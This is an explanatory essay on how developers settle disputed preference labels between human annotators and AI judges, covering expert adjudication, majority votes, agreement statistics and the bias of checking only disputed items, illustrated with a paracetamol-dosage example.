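# Can expert adjudicators supply ground truth for disputed response preferences?

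## Disputed preference labels and the three ways of settling them

A pairwise preference is a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many of these labels and use them to train models to give answers that people like. Early work relied on human annotators. Developers now get many of the labels from an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to pick the better response, and they sometimes use it on pairs that a human has already labelled. When the human and the judge choose differently, the pair is a disputed item, and the developer has to decide how to handle it before training continues.

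Developers usually settle a disputed preference label by turning to an adjudicator, which can be an expert, a few more annotators, or a stronger model. The adjudicator's decision becomes the gold label, the single label that the developer treats as correct. People can easily mistake the gold label for ground truth, a fact about which answer is correct that holds no matter whom the developer asks. Some disputed items have a ground truth, but people disagree about how many do and which adjudicator can find it.

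### From a choice to a reward

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants read a query with two responses side by side and rated which they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other irregular behaviour. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden, and they favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that a label can change even when the same person judges the pair again.

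Developers then use the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators rank outputs. The developer combines the rankings wherever several people rated the same output. The developer then uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which can score any response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

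A disputed label does its work inside the reward model. The standard training loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, comes to this for a single pair:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores a long answer at 2 and a short one at 1, which predicts a 73% chance that the long answer wins. If the gold label favours the long answer, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If it favours the short one, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way, nearly three times as hard. The loss does not depend on whether the label is true or how close the decision was. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, relies on the labels in the same way. It directly raises the likelihood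 of the preferred response relative to the other one, as Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.

Developers use AI judges to label preferences in large part because they cost less than human annotators. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts a human comparison at $2 to $5 and an AI judge at about a tenth of that. These figures are rough, and the ratio already looks dated. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the fee for GPT-6, the most expensive judge they tested, at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, or just over a cent each. Song adds that human annotators often disagree too much on complex reasoning and coding tasks to give a clean training signal. AI judges can also be used to check human labels. A developer who cannot pay two people to label every pair can pay for one person and a judge, then review only the pairs where the two labels differ. But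 judges can be biased, and Song's survey lists some that favour their own model family, longer responses, or whichever response comes first.

### A pair about paracetamol

Suppose a user writes that their back hurts and asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. A short response gives the usual limit of up to two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. A longer response sympathises, suggests gentle movement and a heat pack, and warns that numbness or loss of bladder control requires urgent medical help, but it wrongly gives the daily limit as twelve tablets. A human annotator prefers the longer response, while the AI judge prefers the short one.

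The obvious explanation is that the annotator was charmed by the response and missed the wrong number, while the machine caught it. If so, the label is a correctness error, a preference that rests on a false belief about the responses. But the annotator may have noticed the number and reasoned that the limit appears on the packet anyway, while the warning about bladder control appears on no packet. That would be a value disagreement rather than a slip, because the two judgments weigh the same facts differently, though most doctors would probably call the annotator's choice a terrible trade.

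The judge's choice is just as hard to interpret. The judge may have compared twelve tablets with the known limit, or it may have been swayed by the order of the two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent between runs (above 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1) but strongly favoured one position. Such a judge could pick the short answer on every run because of its position rather than what it says about paracetamol.

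If the labels were swapped, the annotator might have chosen the short answer because they knew the limit, or because they were tired and wanted to finish the batch. The judge might have chosen the long one for its warning, or because it looks thorough. How likely that last reason is depends on what one measures. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between extra length and the verdict for all 21 judges, under a single rubric. Li and colleagues found that JEV, a very cheap judge, fell 13.5 points behind GPT-6 on pairs whose wrong answer was more elaborately written. Both findings can be true, because a judge may show no preference for length on ordinary pairs and still choose wrongly when the more polished answer is the incorrect one, as it is here.

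### Knowledge, numbers or capability

An expert, here a pharmacist, brings knowledge that the annotator and the judge may lack. In practice, "expert" is often used more loosely. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators choose between records of what an AI agent did, and a third, senior annotator resolves their disagreements. In *Peerify* (2026), two language models label each claim from a peer review. Where they differ, a human sees both labels, without knowing which model gave which, and either picks one or rejects both. Some of what an expert adds may come down to time and tools, since an annotator with a search engine can find the paracetamol limit in a minute. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of having people check preference data. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the resulting reward model gained 0.4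 points in average benchmark score. When they also had written guidance for each item, search engines and AI assistants, it gained 3.2 points.

One way to settle a disputed label is to ask more annotators and take the majority vote. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates labelled each answer, and their majority vote decided the final label in the few cases where they disagreed. The vote is meant to overrule one person's lapse or odd taste, which works only if the others don't share it.

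A stronger model offers more knowledge than the first judge, longer reasoning, and no fatigue. Li and colleagues used JEV's decision when its confidence was high and sent the remaining pairs, 31% of 1,610 held-out test pairs, to GPT-6. In the large-scale stage of Liu and colleagues' pipeline, a group of language models made the final decision on pairs whose existing label contradicted the current reward model, without human review.

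Some developers skip adjudication and drop disputed pairs. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) keeps only pairs on which the human check matches the automatic preference. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement among three annotators. Since two out of three is only 67%, this keeps only unanimous pairs. The paracetamol pair would then be discarded, and a reward model would lose whatever it might have learned from it about wrong doses.

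### What "who is right?" runs together

At least three questions hide in that phrase. Which label is true? Which label predicts what users want? Whose decision should stand?

The pharmacist can settle the factual question of the daily limit. That does not fully settle the preference label, because someone still has to judge how much the long answer's wrong dose of twelve tablets matters compared with its warmth and useful warning. With paracetamol that judgement is easy, since an overdose can destroy the liver. If the long answer had only misspelt a brand name, most of the argument would be about how much the error mattered.

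Predicting what users prefer is a different matter, because a survey could accurately show that seven in ten users prefer the long answer even though its dose is wrong. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model that assumes a hidden human preference score for each item. It treats the AI judge's score as a rescaled copy of that score, plus shifts that depend on features such as length or sentiment. They grant that a gap between human and judge may reflect a bias in the judge, a harmless difference or a bias in the humans. They still argue that, if the goal is alignment with humans, one should correct the judge relative to human preferences. If the public likes the long answer, that correction moves the judge towards the overdose. One could instead aim for what users would prefer if they knew the dose was wrong, but somebody would first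 have to establish the correct dose.

Even when a dispute has no factual answer, someone still needs the authority to settle it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, and the designers may then overrule them freely. They can supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they can hold some authority of their own, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgments. Coyne treats the correctness of a medication dosage as a matter of evidence about facts. On this account, the choice between an excited and a neutral tone has no objective answer and falls mainly to the designers. A single label for the paracetamol pair covers both dosage and tone, which is why Coyne recommends that developers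 collect judgments on each dimension separately.

The choice of adjudicator depends on the question. A pharmacist is well qualified to judge the paracetamol dose but has no special standing on how friendly a chatbot should be. A representative panel is the natural source for what users want. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines whether changing the population of annotators changes the answer. It may well change the answer about preferences, but it should not change the paracetamol limit. A stronger model might do well at establishing the truth or at prediction, but it is hard to see what authority it could have beyond what the developer gives it.

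### Measuring agreement

Much of the evidence about adjudicators consists of agreement figures, and these mislead easily. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Two raters who nearly always say "long" will score well on it even if neither reads the answers. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. For two raters the common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

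The term p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement the two would reach by labelling at random, each at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Imagine a human and a judge who label 100 health questions, each with a short and a long answer:

| | Judge prefers long | Judge prefers short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefers long | 78 | 10 | 88 |
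| Human prefers short | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. But each prefers the long answer 88% of the time, so by chance they would both choose the long answer on 77.4% of pairs (0.88 × 0.88) and the short answer on 1.4%. Expected chance agreement (p_e) is therefore about 0.789, and kappa is 0.011 / 0.211, or roughly 0.05. If the labels had split evenly, with 40 pairs in each agreeing cell and 10 in each disagreeing cell, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

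The human preferred the short answer on 12 pairs, and the judge agreed on only 2 of them. If those 12 are the pairs with a wrong dose, the most important failure is not visible in the 80% agreement rate. But kappa can also be low simply because one label is rare. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two chance-corrected coefficients that a dominant label lowers less. For the table above, they are 0.60 and 0.75. The same labels therefore give values from 0.05 to 0.80 depending on the measure, so any one of these numbers should be read alongside the table.

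Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa need the same care. On MT-Bench, a set of response pairs with expert human labels, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 79% to 85% for their 21 judges but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance correction, their explanation for the difference, cannot account for all of it. With chance agreement at one third, the figure they give, 85% raw agreement would yield a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes items that humans called ties, which probably explains much of the gap.

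For larger panels, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, chooses the agreement measure to suit the study design. Fleiss' kappa suits three or more raters, who may change from item to item, provided each item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. Caban objects to the habit of calling any kappa above 0.61 "substantial", a label from a behavioural science scale that has no special standing here.

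When raters give scores instead of choices, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Suppose two pharmacists rank a set of answers identically, but one scores each answer two points lower than the other does. If the variance between answers is 4, the constant gap adds a rater variance of 2, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

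None of these numbers measures truth. Caban points out that raters who share a distorted input will agree on the distortion. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that people and models may look aligned because they have the same biases. On graded ratings, the 11 models they tested, now old, tracked non-experts more closely than experts. They speculate that this may be because non-experts and models both rely on surface features. Model judges have since become much better at spotting correct answers. On JudgeBench, whose labels rest on objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. But better judges can still share a bias with human raters. If the judge had also missed the twelve tablets, both labels would have favoured the long answer,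 agreement would have gone up, and no adjudicator would have seen the pair.

### Four positions

Some argue that subject experts should decide, because many disputes depend on facts that ordinary annotators and judges get wrong. Others would take a majority vote of several further annotators, because individual errors and quirks cancel out and the finished model will serve ordinary people. Those who favour a stronger model argue that it can check claims more thoroughly and consistently than people can, and cheaply enough to check everything. Still others hold that many disputes have no true label, so the developer should keep the disagreement, for instance as a soft label that records the share of annotators who preferred each response. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts, treating their disagreements as part of what there is to understand.

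The three ways of settling disputed labels differ on how far to trust the experts. If pharmacists agree on the dose but split on which answer is better, an expert's verdict on the pair is partly knowledge and partly one more opinion. They also differ on whether anyone looking at a disputed item can tell a correctness error from a value disagreement, since an annotator who missed the twelve-tablet dose and one who noticed it but preferred the answer anyway leave the same label. Finally, they differ on the damage a confident gold label does when it is wrong or when the pair has no correct label. If the label favors the long answer, a reward model trained on it learns to score a dangerous dose highly, and a judge that picked the short answer is marked wrong.

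## The case for the expert's verdict, and how adjudication can mislead

The plainest reason to let an expert settle a dispute is that experts notice errors other people miss. A pharmacist reading the paracetamol pair would probably notice the number twelve, because the real limit of eight tablets comes up at the counter every day. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a language model and a group of physicians adapted HealthBench, a public set of health consultations with physician-written marking criteria, to Japanese medicine. After the model had drafted the changes and one specialist had reviewed each case, two more physicians found five criteria, out of 1,020, that had been adapted only superficially. In one, a Japanese institution had replaced a foreign one, but the service it was supposed to provide does not exist in Japan, which someone without local knowledge would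 have missed.

An expert can also point to evidence. Once the pharmacist shows the annotator the leaflet in the packet, the verdict rests on the leaflet rather than on the pharmacist's standing. A written reason also lets other people hold the expert to account. Hisada and colleagues published the physicians' reasons for their changes. The records do not show which physician gave which reason, but another doctor can still read a reason and say it is wrong.

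Experts can also reject the question itself, which a forced choice between two responses does not allow. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to mark language models' written answers to exam questions. In 167 of 1,200 judgments, the expert rejected the question as unclear or invalid. On the 743 judgments kept for comparison, the experts accepted 220 answers as correct and the AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 270. A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the conflicts to find their causes. The experts tended to react to clinically or linguistically important errors, such as medical terms that do not exist. The AI judge relied on how closely an answer overlapped with the official one and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. Some conflicts were less clear-cut, because the answer fitted a valid reading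 of the question that the examiners had not intended.

### Rechecking every conflict

The most thorough test of expert adjudication, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), used an earlier generation of models. It drew on four datasets in which each item has a short text, a source, and a label for whether the text is factually consistent with the source. The texts are news summaries (MNBM), chatbot replies (BEGIN), claims based on Wikipedia (VitaminC) and paraphrases (PAWS). The researchers sampled 160 items from each dataset. They gave every item to GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with four differently worded prompts, averaged the resulting probabilities, and took the more likely label as the ensemble's answer.

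Two experts checked each item where the ensemble's answer differed from the original label. They rated the items separately, in shuffled order, without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. Their decisions became the gold labels for these items. Where the ensemble and the original label matched, the original label became the gold label without expert review.

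Anyone would recognize many of the errors they found once someone pointed them out. One PAWS source describes a man born with "his twin Charles", and the rewritten sentence gives him a "twin father", yet the original label was "consistent". In BEGIN, the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent", although the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for that year.

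Dividing the share of labels that the experts overturned by the share in dispute shows how often they sided with the models:

| Dataset | Items in dispute | Original label wrong | Disputes decided for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Across the 640 items this comes to about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. (The counts are approximate, since the paper also gives 222 as the number of items that the experts rated.) Anyone who treated the original labels as truth would have marked the ensemble wrong in those 84 cases, when it was right. But the experts upheld the original label in more than half of the disputes. Measured against the gold labels, the original labels were right about 87% of the time and the ensemble about 85%. The models were better than reported, as the paper's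 title suggests, but no better than the labels they were supposed to correct. Replacing every disputed label with the ensemble's would have corrected about 84 labels and introduced about 98 errors.

Nahum and colleagues took the ensemble's averaged probability as its confidence, and found that experts sided with the ensemble more often as that confidence rose. When it exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were errors. A disagreement alone was little guide to whether the label or the ensemble was right, but a confident one was a good reason to have an expert check the label. Expert review was still needed, because up to a third of the labels disputed with that much confidence were correct. Experts also sided more often with each of the four models tested as its confidence rose, though the trend was much flatter for Mistral 7B.

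The best evidence in the two experts' favour may be how their labels changed when they discussed them. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had found a contradiction that the other had missed. Contradictions are easy to miss but hard to deny once someone points them out. Three crowd workers labelling alone did not have this help. Of the texts that all three labelled consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the gold label. The researchers had deliberately screened the workers only lightly, though, so better-trained annotators would probably miss less.

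All of this concerns a question whose answer a person can point to on the page, but preference labels often concern something vaguer. Nahum and colleagues repeated part of their work on SummEval, where people rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and relevance. There they avoided calling any labels errors. They tested only whether the models or the crowd workers came closer to the experts' median rating, and the models did at every level of confidence. This claim has to be weaker because a coherence rating far from the expert median is not a mistake in the way that "twin father" is.

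### When the second human backs the machine

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports similar conflicts on a larger scale. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the 2024 track, 45 systems answered questions and cited a source for each sentence. Trained human judges and GPT-4o then labelled the same sentences according to whether the cited passage gave full, partial or no support. On the 22 topics where the humans did not see the model's label, the two agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentences.

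The researchers then had an independent human judge label a random sample of 537 conflicts from scratch. For the topics that the first judges had labelled unaided, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the first human judge only 31%. Looking at individual cases, the researchers found that human judges had missed supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage. The researchers suspect that these judges also sometimes relied on what they already knew about the topic when the passage offered no support. GPT-4o also made mistakes, confusing police with security specialists and giving credit for partial support when the passage merely shared a theme with the sentence.

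The two percentages add up to 82%, so the independent judge agreed with neither side in nearly a fifth of these conflicts, which is possible because there are more than two labels. The judges also favored different labels. In the sampled conflicts, the first human judges chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent judge chose "full support" half the time. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from where each judge set the boundaries between labels, since the labels of a judge who leans towards full support will be closer to those of a judge who leans towards partial support than to those of one who leans towards no support.

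Both studies show that a human expert may not side with the human annotator. A careful adjudicator will often find that the annotator read carelessly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by now, and experts would probably side with today's model judges in a larger share of such conflicts. This doesn't count against asking an expert, because without the recheck nobody would have known which side to believe.

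### Errors that both sides share

Sending only disputed items to the expert saves expert time, but it misses the items that both labelers got wrong in the same way. Suppose an annotator and an AI judge label 100 pairs, each of which has a correct answer. They agree on 65 pairs, but are both wrong on 5 of those. A perfect expert checks the 35 disputed pairs and finds the judge right on 20 and the annotator right on 15.

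| | Truly correct | Correct according to the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 60 + 20 = 80 | 65 + 20 = 85 |
| Annotator | 60 + 15 = 75 | 65 + 15 = 80 |

The judge and the annotator both look five points more accurate than they are, because the gold labels count their five shared errors as correct. This raises both scores equally, so the judge's lead stays the same. The procedure is therefore fine for deciding which of the two is more accurate, but a bad way to decide whether the judge is accurate enough to work alone.

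The overstatement can be much worse for the errors that matter most. Suppose that in all five shared errors, both parties preferred a response with a dangerous dose. Suppose also that the disputed pairs contain ten more such responses, the only others in the set, and that the judge rejected eight of them. Based on the disputed pairs the expert reviewed, the judge appears to catch 80% of dangerous doses, but the true figure is 8 out of 15, or 53%.

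Medical laboratories faced this problem long before language models were used as judges. In discrepant analysis, a laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, runs a third test on the specimens where they conflict, and revises the conflicting results to match the third test. Statisticians disliked the practice. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) calculated the bias and found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is. Hadgu (2001) called the method biased and unscientific in the full title of *Discrepant analysis*. In its draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), the US Food and Drug Administration told manufacturers not to present the revised results at all, because nobody has tested the assumption that two agreeing tests are right.

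The draft concedes that a perfect third test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. In the worked example, the comparison did preserve the gap in overall accuracy, but the agency was concerned with sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and of healthy patients that a test classifies correctly. Calculating them requires knowing how many patients are truly sick, which is unknown until someone checks the cases on which the tests agree. The same problem applies to the dangerous doses.

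FDA is harsher about an imperfect third test, saying that its results provide no useful information about the new test's performance. Every human expert is imperfect, so this view, taken literally, would rule out most adjudication. It seems too strong for an expert whose mistakes are random. If the expert in the example got one dispute in ten wrong at random, the expected score would be 19.5 to 15.5, and the judge would still lead, by a smaller margin. An expert who consistently favors one side does more harm. If the expert preferred warm answers and so awarded the annotator just three of the disputes that the judge should have won, the score would become 17 to 18, and the judge would appear less accurate than the annotator.

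Laboratories still differ on what to do with the third test. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 conflicting results, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved" to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its conflicts and published the findings, but kept them out of the performance figures. The second approach seems better for preference labels too, because readers get the unrevised comparison and can see the expert's verdicts on the conflicts separately.

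The same criticism applies to part of the study by Nahum and colleagues. Their experts did not check about 458 of the 640 items, because the ensemble agreed with the original label. If the experts judged the disputed items correctly, the error rates they found are therefore minimums. A gold label could differ from the original only where the experts had sided with the ensemble, so every correction raised the ensemble's score. Its two members, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each gained ten points of accuracy, to 83% and 81%. The size of these gains is a real finding, but the procedure guaranteed that the scores would move in that direction. FDA's draft calls it "unscientific and potentially very misleading" to judge a new test by a procedure that uses the same test.

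GPT-4o offers somewhat cleaner evidence because it was not part of the ensemble, and its accuracy still rose from 74% to 83%. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the ensemble probably flagged labels that GPT-4o would also dispute. Models trained on the original labels did worse instead. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on them, dropped from second place to eighth out of nine.

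### Why both sides match the gold label

People often defend an adjudicated gold label by pointing out that the original raters agree with it. They could hardly do otherwise. Suppose raters A and B each choose one of two labels for every item, and they agree on a share m of the items. Let a be the share on which A matches the gold label, and b the share on which B does. Where A and B agree, the adjudicator leaves their label alone and both of them match it. Where they differ, the adjudicator has to pick one of their two labels, so exactly one of them matches. Adding these up gives:

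a + b = 2m + (1 − m) = 1 + m

In the worked example, the two rates of match with the gold label add up to 1 plus the mutual agreement (0.85 + 0.80 = 1 + 0.65). The labels in the study by Nahum and colleagues follow the same rule, with match rates of 87% and 85% and a mutual agreement of 72%. The average match with the gold label is therefore (1 + m)/2, where m is the mutual agreement. This average is fixed before the adjudicator reads any responses, so an adjudicator who flipped a coin for every dispute would produce the same one.

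In the study by Hisada and colleagues, for example, two physicians separately decided whether a model's response met each criterion, and the author group, with physician co-authors at its centre, settled the disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with balanced F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold labels. The last two scores add up to 1.756, exactly as the formula predicts. The exact match must be partly luck, because balanced F1 is not a simple share of matching labels and the sets of items differ slightly (911 that the two physicians shared and 997 with a gold label). Still, the scores of 0.858 and 0.898 give almost no information about whether the gold labels are right, although they look like a strong endorsement. They show little more than that the adjudicators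 sided with one physician somewhat more often than with the other.

This affects how one should read the scores of AI graders. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader configurations against the gold labels and got scores from 0.795 to 0.851. They observe that all nine scored higher than the physicians did against each other (0.756). But the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold labels, higher than any of the graders. That comparison is unfair in the opposite direction, because the physicians' judgments, unlike the graders', went into the gold labels. Scoring another physician whose labels were not used to make the gold set could settle the question.

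Failing that, one can compare both AI graders and physicians with individual physicians. Hisada and colleagues did something close to this on 52 of their cases for which HealthBench has published physician labels. AI graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against those physicians, who scored 0.728 among themselves, so the graders did worse than the physicians by this measure. The labels and language are different, so this result does not overturn the Japanese one, but it makes "better than physician agreement" sound much less impressive.

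### What the adjudicator knows

An adjudicator who knows that one label came from an AI judge may trust it too much or too little, and blinding is meant to prevent that. The mildest form hides the source of each label. Nahum and colleagues went further and hid the labels themselves until their experts had made their own judgments.

In the TREC study, human judges agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time without seeing its label, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw the label before giving their own. Because the topics were different, the label may not account for the whole rise. Some of the label's influence may also be harmless, since a judge who sees "full support" could go back to a sentence they had skipped and change their mind for a good reason. But people also anchor on what they have just been told, and a model that explains its label may sway them further.

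The remaining conflicts between the human judges and GPT-4o hint that anchoring played a part. If the judges had taken the model's label as a prompt to look again, they should have considered the cases where they still overruled it most carefully. The independent judge sided with them in 37% of those conflicts, compared with 31% when they had worked unaided, and still sided with GPT-4o in 52%. That is a small improvement if they did look again, although the change of topics makes it hard to be sure.

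Blinding is harder with pairwise preferences than with labels such as "consistent". A pharmacist who has heard that AI judges tend to choose long answers may guess which response the judge chose. If the pharmacist sees only disputed pairs, they also know that someone objected to the obvious answer in every pair, and they may start looking for reasons to reject it.

In many of these studies the experts are also the authors. Both experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues were authors, as were the people who settled disagreements between the physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues. There is a good reason to use authors, since they know the guidelines better than anyone, but they may also hope for a particular result. Hiding the labels makes it hard for them to favour one side, even unintentionally, but it cannot stop two authors from sharing a reading of the guidelines that other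 competent people would reject. If both believe that a single unsupported detail makes a whole summary inconsistent, they will agree with each other repeatedly, and their agreement will not show whether the rule is sensible. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their physicians, who marked the responses in the same session in which they were revising the marking criteria, so they were not an independent panel applying a finished standard.

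### Repairing the procedure

Most of these faults are fairly easy to fix. First, the expert can record a choice and a reason before seeing either of the existing labels. The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues and the independent judge at TREC both labelled from scratch in this way. For preference pairs, the expert should also be able to answer that the two responses are equally good or that the question makes no sense. Otherwise, the verdict on every such pair will count one of the two existing labels as correct.

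Shared errors need a different remedy, which FDA's draft describes. The expert checks all the disputed items and a random sample of the agreed ones, and the researcher uses the sample to correct the totals. In a set of 1,000 pairs with the same proportions as before, 650 are agreed and 50 of those are wrong. An expert who rechecked a random 100 of the 650 would expect to find about eight errors. From that the developer could estimate that between 20 and 80 of the agreed pairs are wrong, and that the judge's accuracy is between 77% and 83% rather than the apparent 85%. The expert would read these 100 pairs in addition to the 350 disputed ones. The sample also helps with blinding, because the expert can no longer assume that every pair was disputed. FDA warns that a precise estimate may need such a large sample that checking everything would be simpler. That is likely to be true of rare but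 serious errors, such as a dangerous dose.

Some researchers think that the disputed cases can be enough if the missing information comes from elsewhere. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares an updated diagnostic model with its previous version. Experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 episodes, and a statistical model combined their verdicts with other estimates. The resulting estimate of the updated version's specificity was 87.5%, compared with 88.9% in a separate validation. Its uncertainty interval was wider, at 83.9% to 92.0% instead of 86.2% to 91.2%. This procedure is much more careful than correcting the disputed labels and recalculating the score, but it depends on trustworthy outside estimates, which the developer of a new AI judge may not have.

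A second adjudicator guards against the peculiarities of the first. Before they talked, the two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on only 75.7% of the items they both rated, so with a single expert, many gold labels would have depended on which of the two was used. Lasik and colleagues gave all six of their experts the same 15 control items, found that one expert was badly out of line with the rest, and dropped that person's 184 judgments. If that person had been the only adjudicator, nobody would have had a reason to doubt the labels.

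The second adjudicator has to be truly independent. Thakur and colleagues also gave their 537 conflicts to another language model, Llama 3.1 405B. On the topics that the humans had labelled unaided, its chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human judges, a far wider gap than the independent human produced. Two experts who trained or wrote the guidelines together could similarly support each other's verdicts.

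If two independent experts still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the developer can record the item as unresolved instead of forcing a winner. Nahum and colleagues had very few such items, and they allowed that people might simply have read the text differently, without either side being wrong.

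## The case for a majority of further annotators

A single expert's verdict depends partly on which expert the developer asks, and an ordinary annotator may choose differently a few days later. Asking several people and taking the majority vote makes the label depend less on any one of them. If one annotator picked the long paracetamol answer because they were tired, two more alert annotators can outvote them. The developer also doesn't have to know in advance which annotator is the most reliable.

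### How much counting helps

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out a theorem about majority votes between two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that one option is correct whatever the group decides, that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

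If three annotators are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35.2%, so the majority is less accurate than a single annotator.

| Voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right on 90% of easy pairs and 10% of misleading ones |
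|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 74.6% |
| Very many | near 100% | near 0% | near 75% |

Annotators could do worse than a coin on the paracetamol pair because few people know the daily limit by heart, twelve tablets sounds plausible, and the long answer looks more careful. More votes can then make a shared mistake look more certain. When five annotators who are each right 40% of the time all agree, they are wrong in 88% of cases, yet a developer would probably trust a 5–0 vote more than any other. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be fully correct, but two who agree completely could have any score, including zero.

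### Mistakes with a common cause

Annotators who work separately still do not cast independent votes in Condorcet's sense, because they read the same two responses under the same guidelines, and whatever misleads one of them will tend to mislead the rest. The same is true of AI judges. In the example in the last column of the table, three quarters of the pairs are easy, and each annotator gets 90% of them right. The other quarter are misleading, and each annotator gets only 10% of those right. The average annotator is right 70% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 74.6% of the time, and adding more votes never raises this above 75%. Extra votes remove the occasional slips on the easy pairs but make errors on the misleading pairs almost certain.

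Disputed items are a harder test, because disputes are more common on misleading pairs. Suppose the AI judge is right on 90% of easy pairs and 90% of misleading ones, and within each kind errs independently of the annotator. The judge and the annotator then disagree on 18% of the easy pairs and 82% of the misleading ones, so misleading pairs make up 60% of the disputes. A majority of five further annotators is right on only 40% of these disputes, while the judge they are supposed to check is right on 79%. These figures are invented, and a weaker judge would be right less often. But they show that annotators' accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to their accuracy on disputed ones.

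Showing annotators the AI judge's label makes their own labels depend on it more directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people labelling a subjective task often accepted a language model's suggestions, which shifted the resulting "ground truth" towards those suggestions. Five further annotators who have seen the judge's choice may partly be repeating it.

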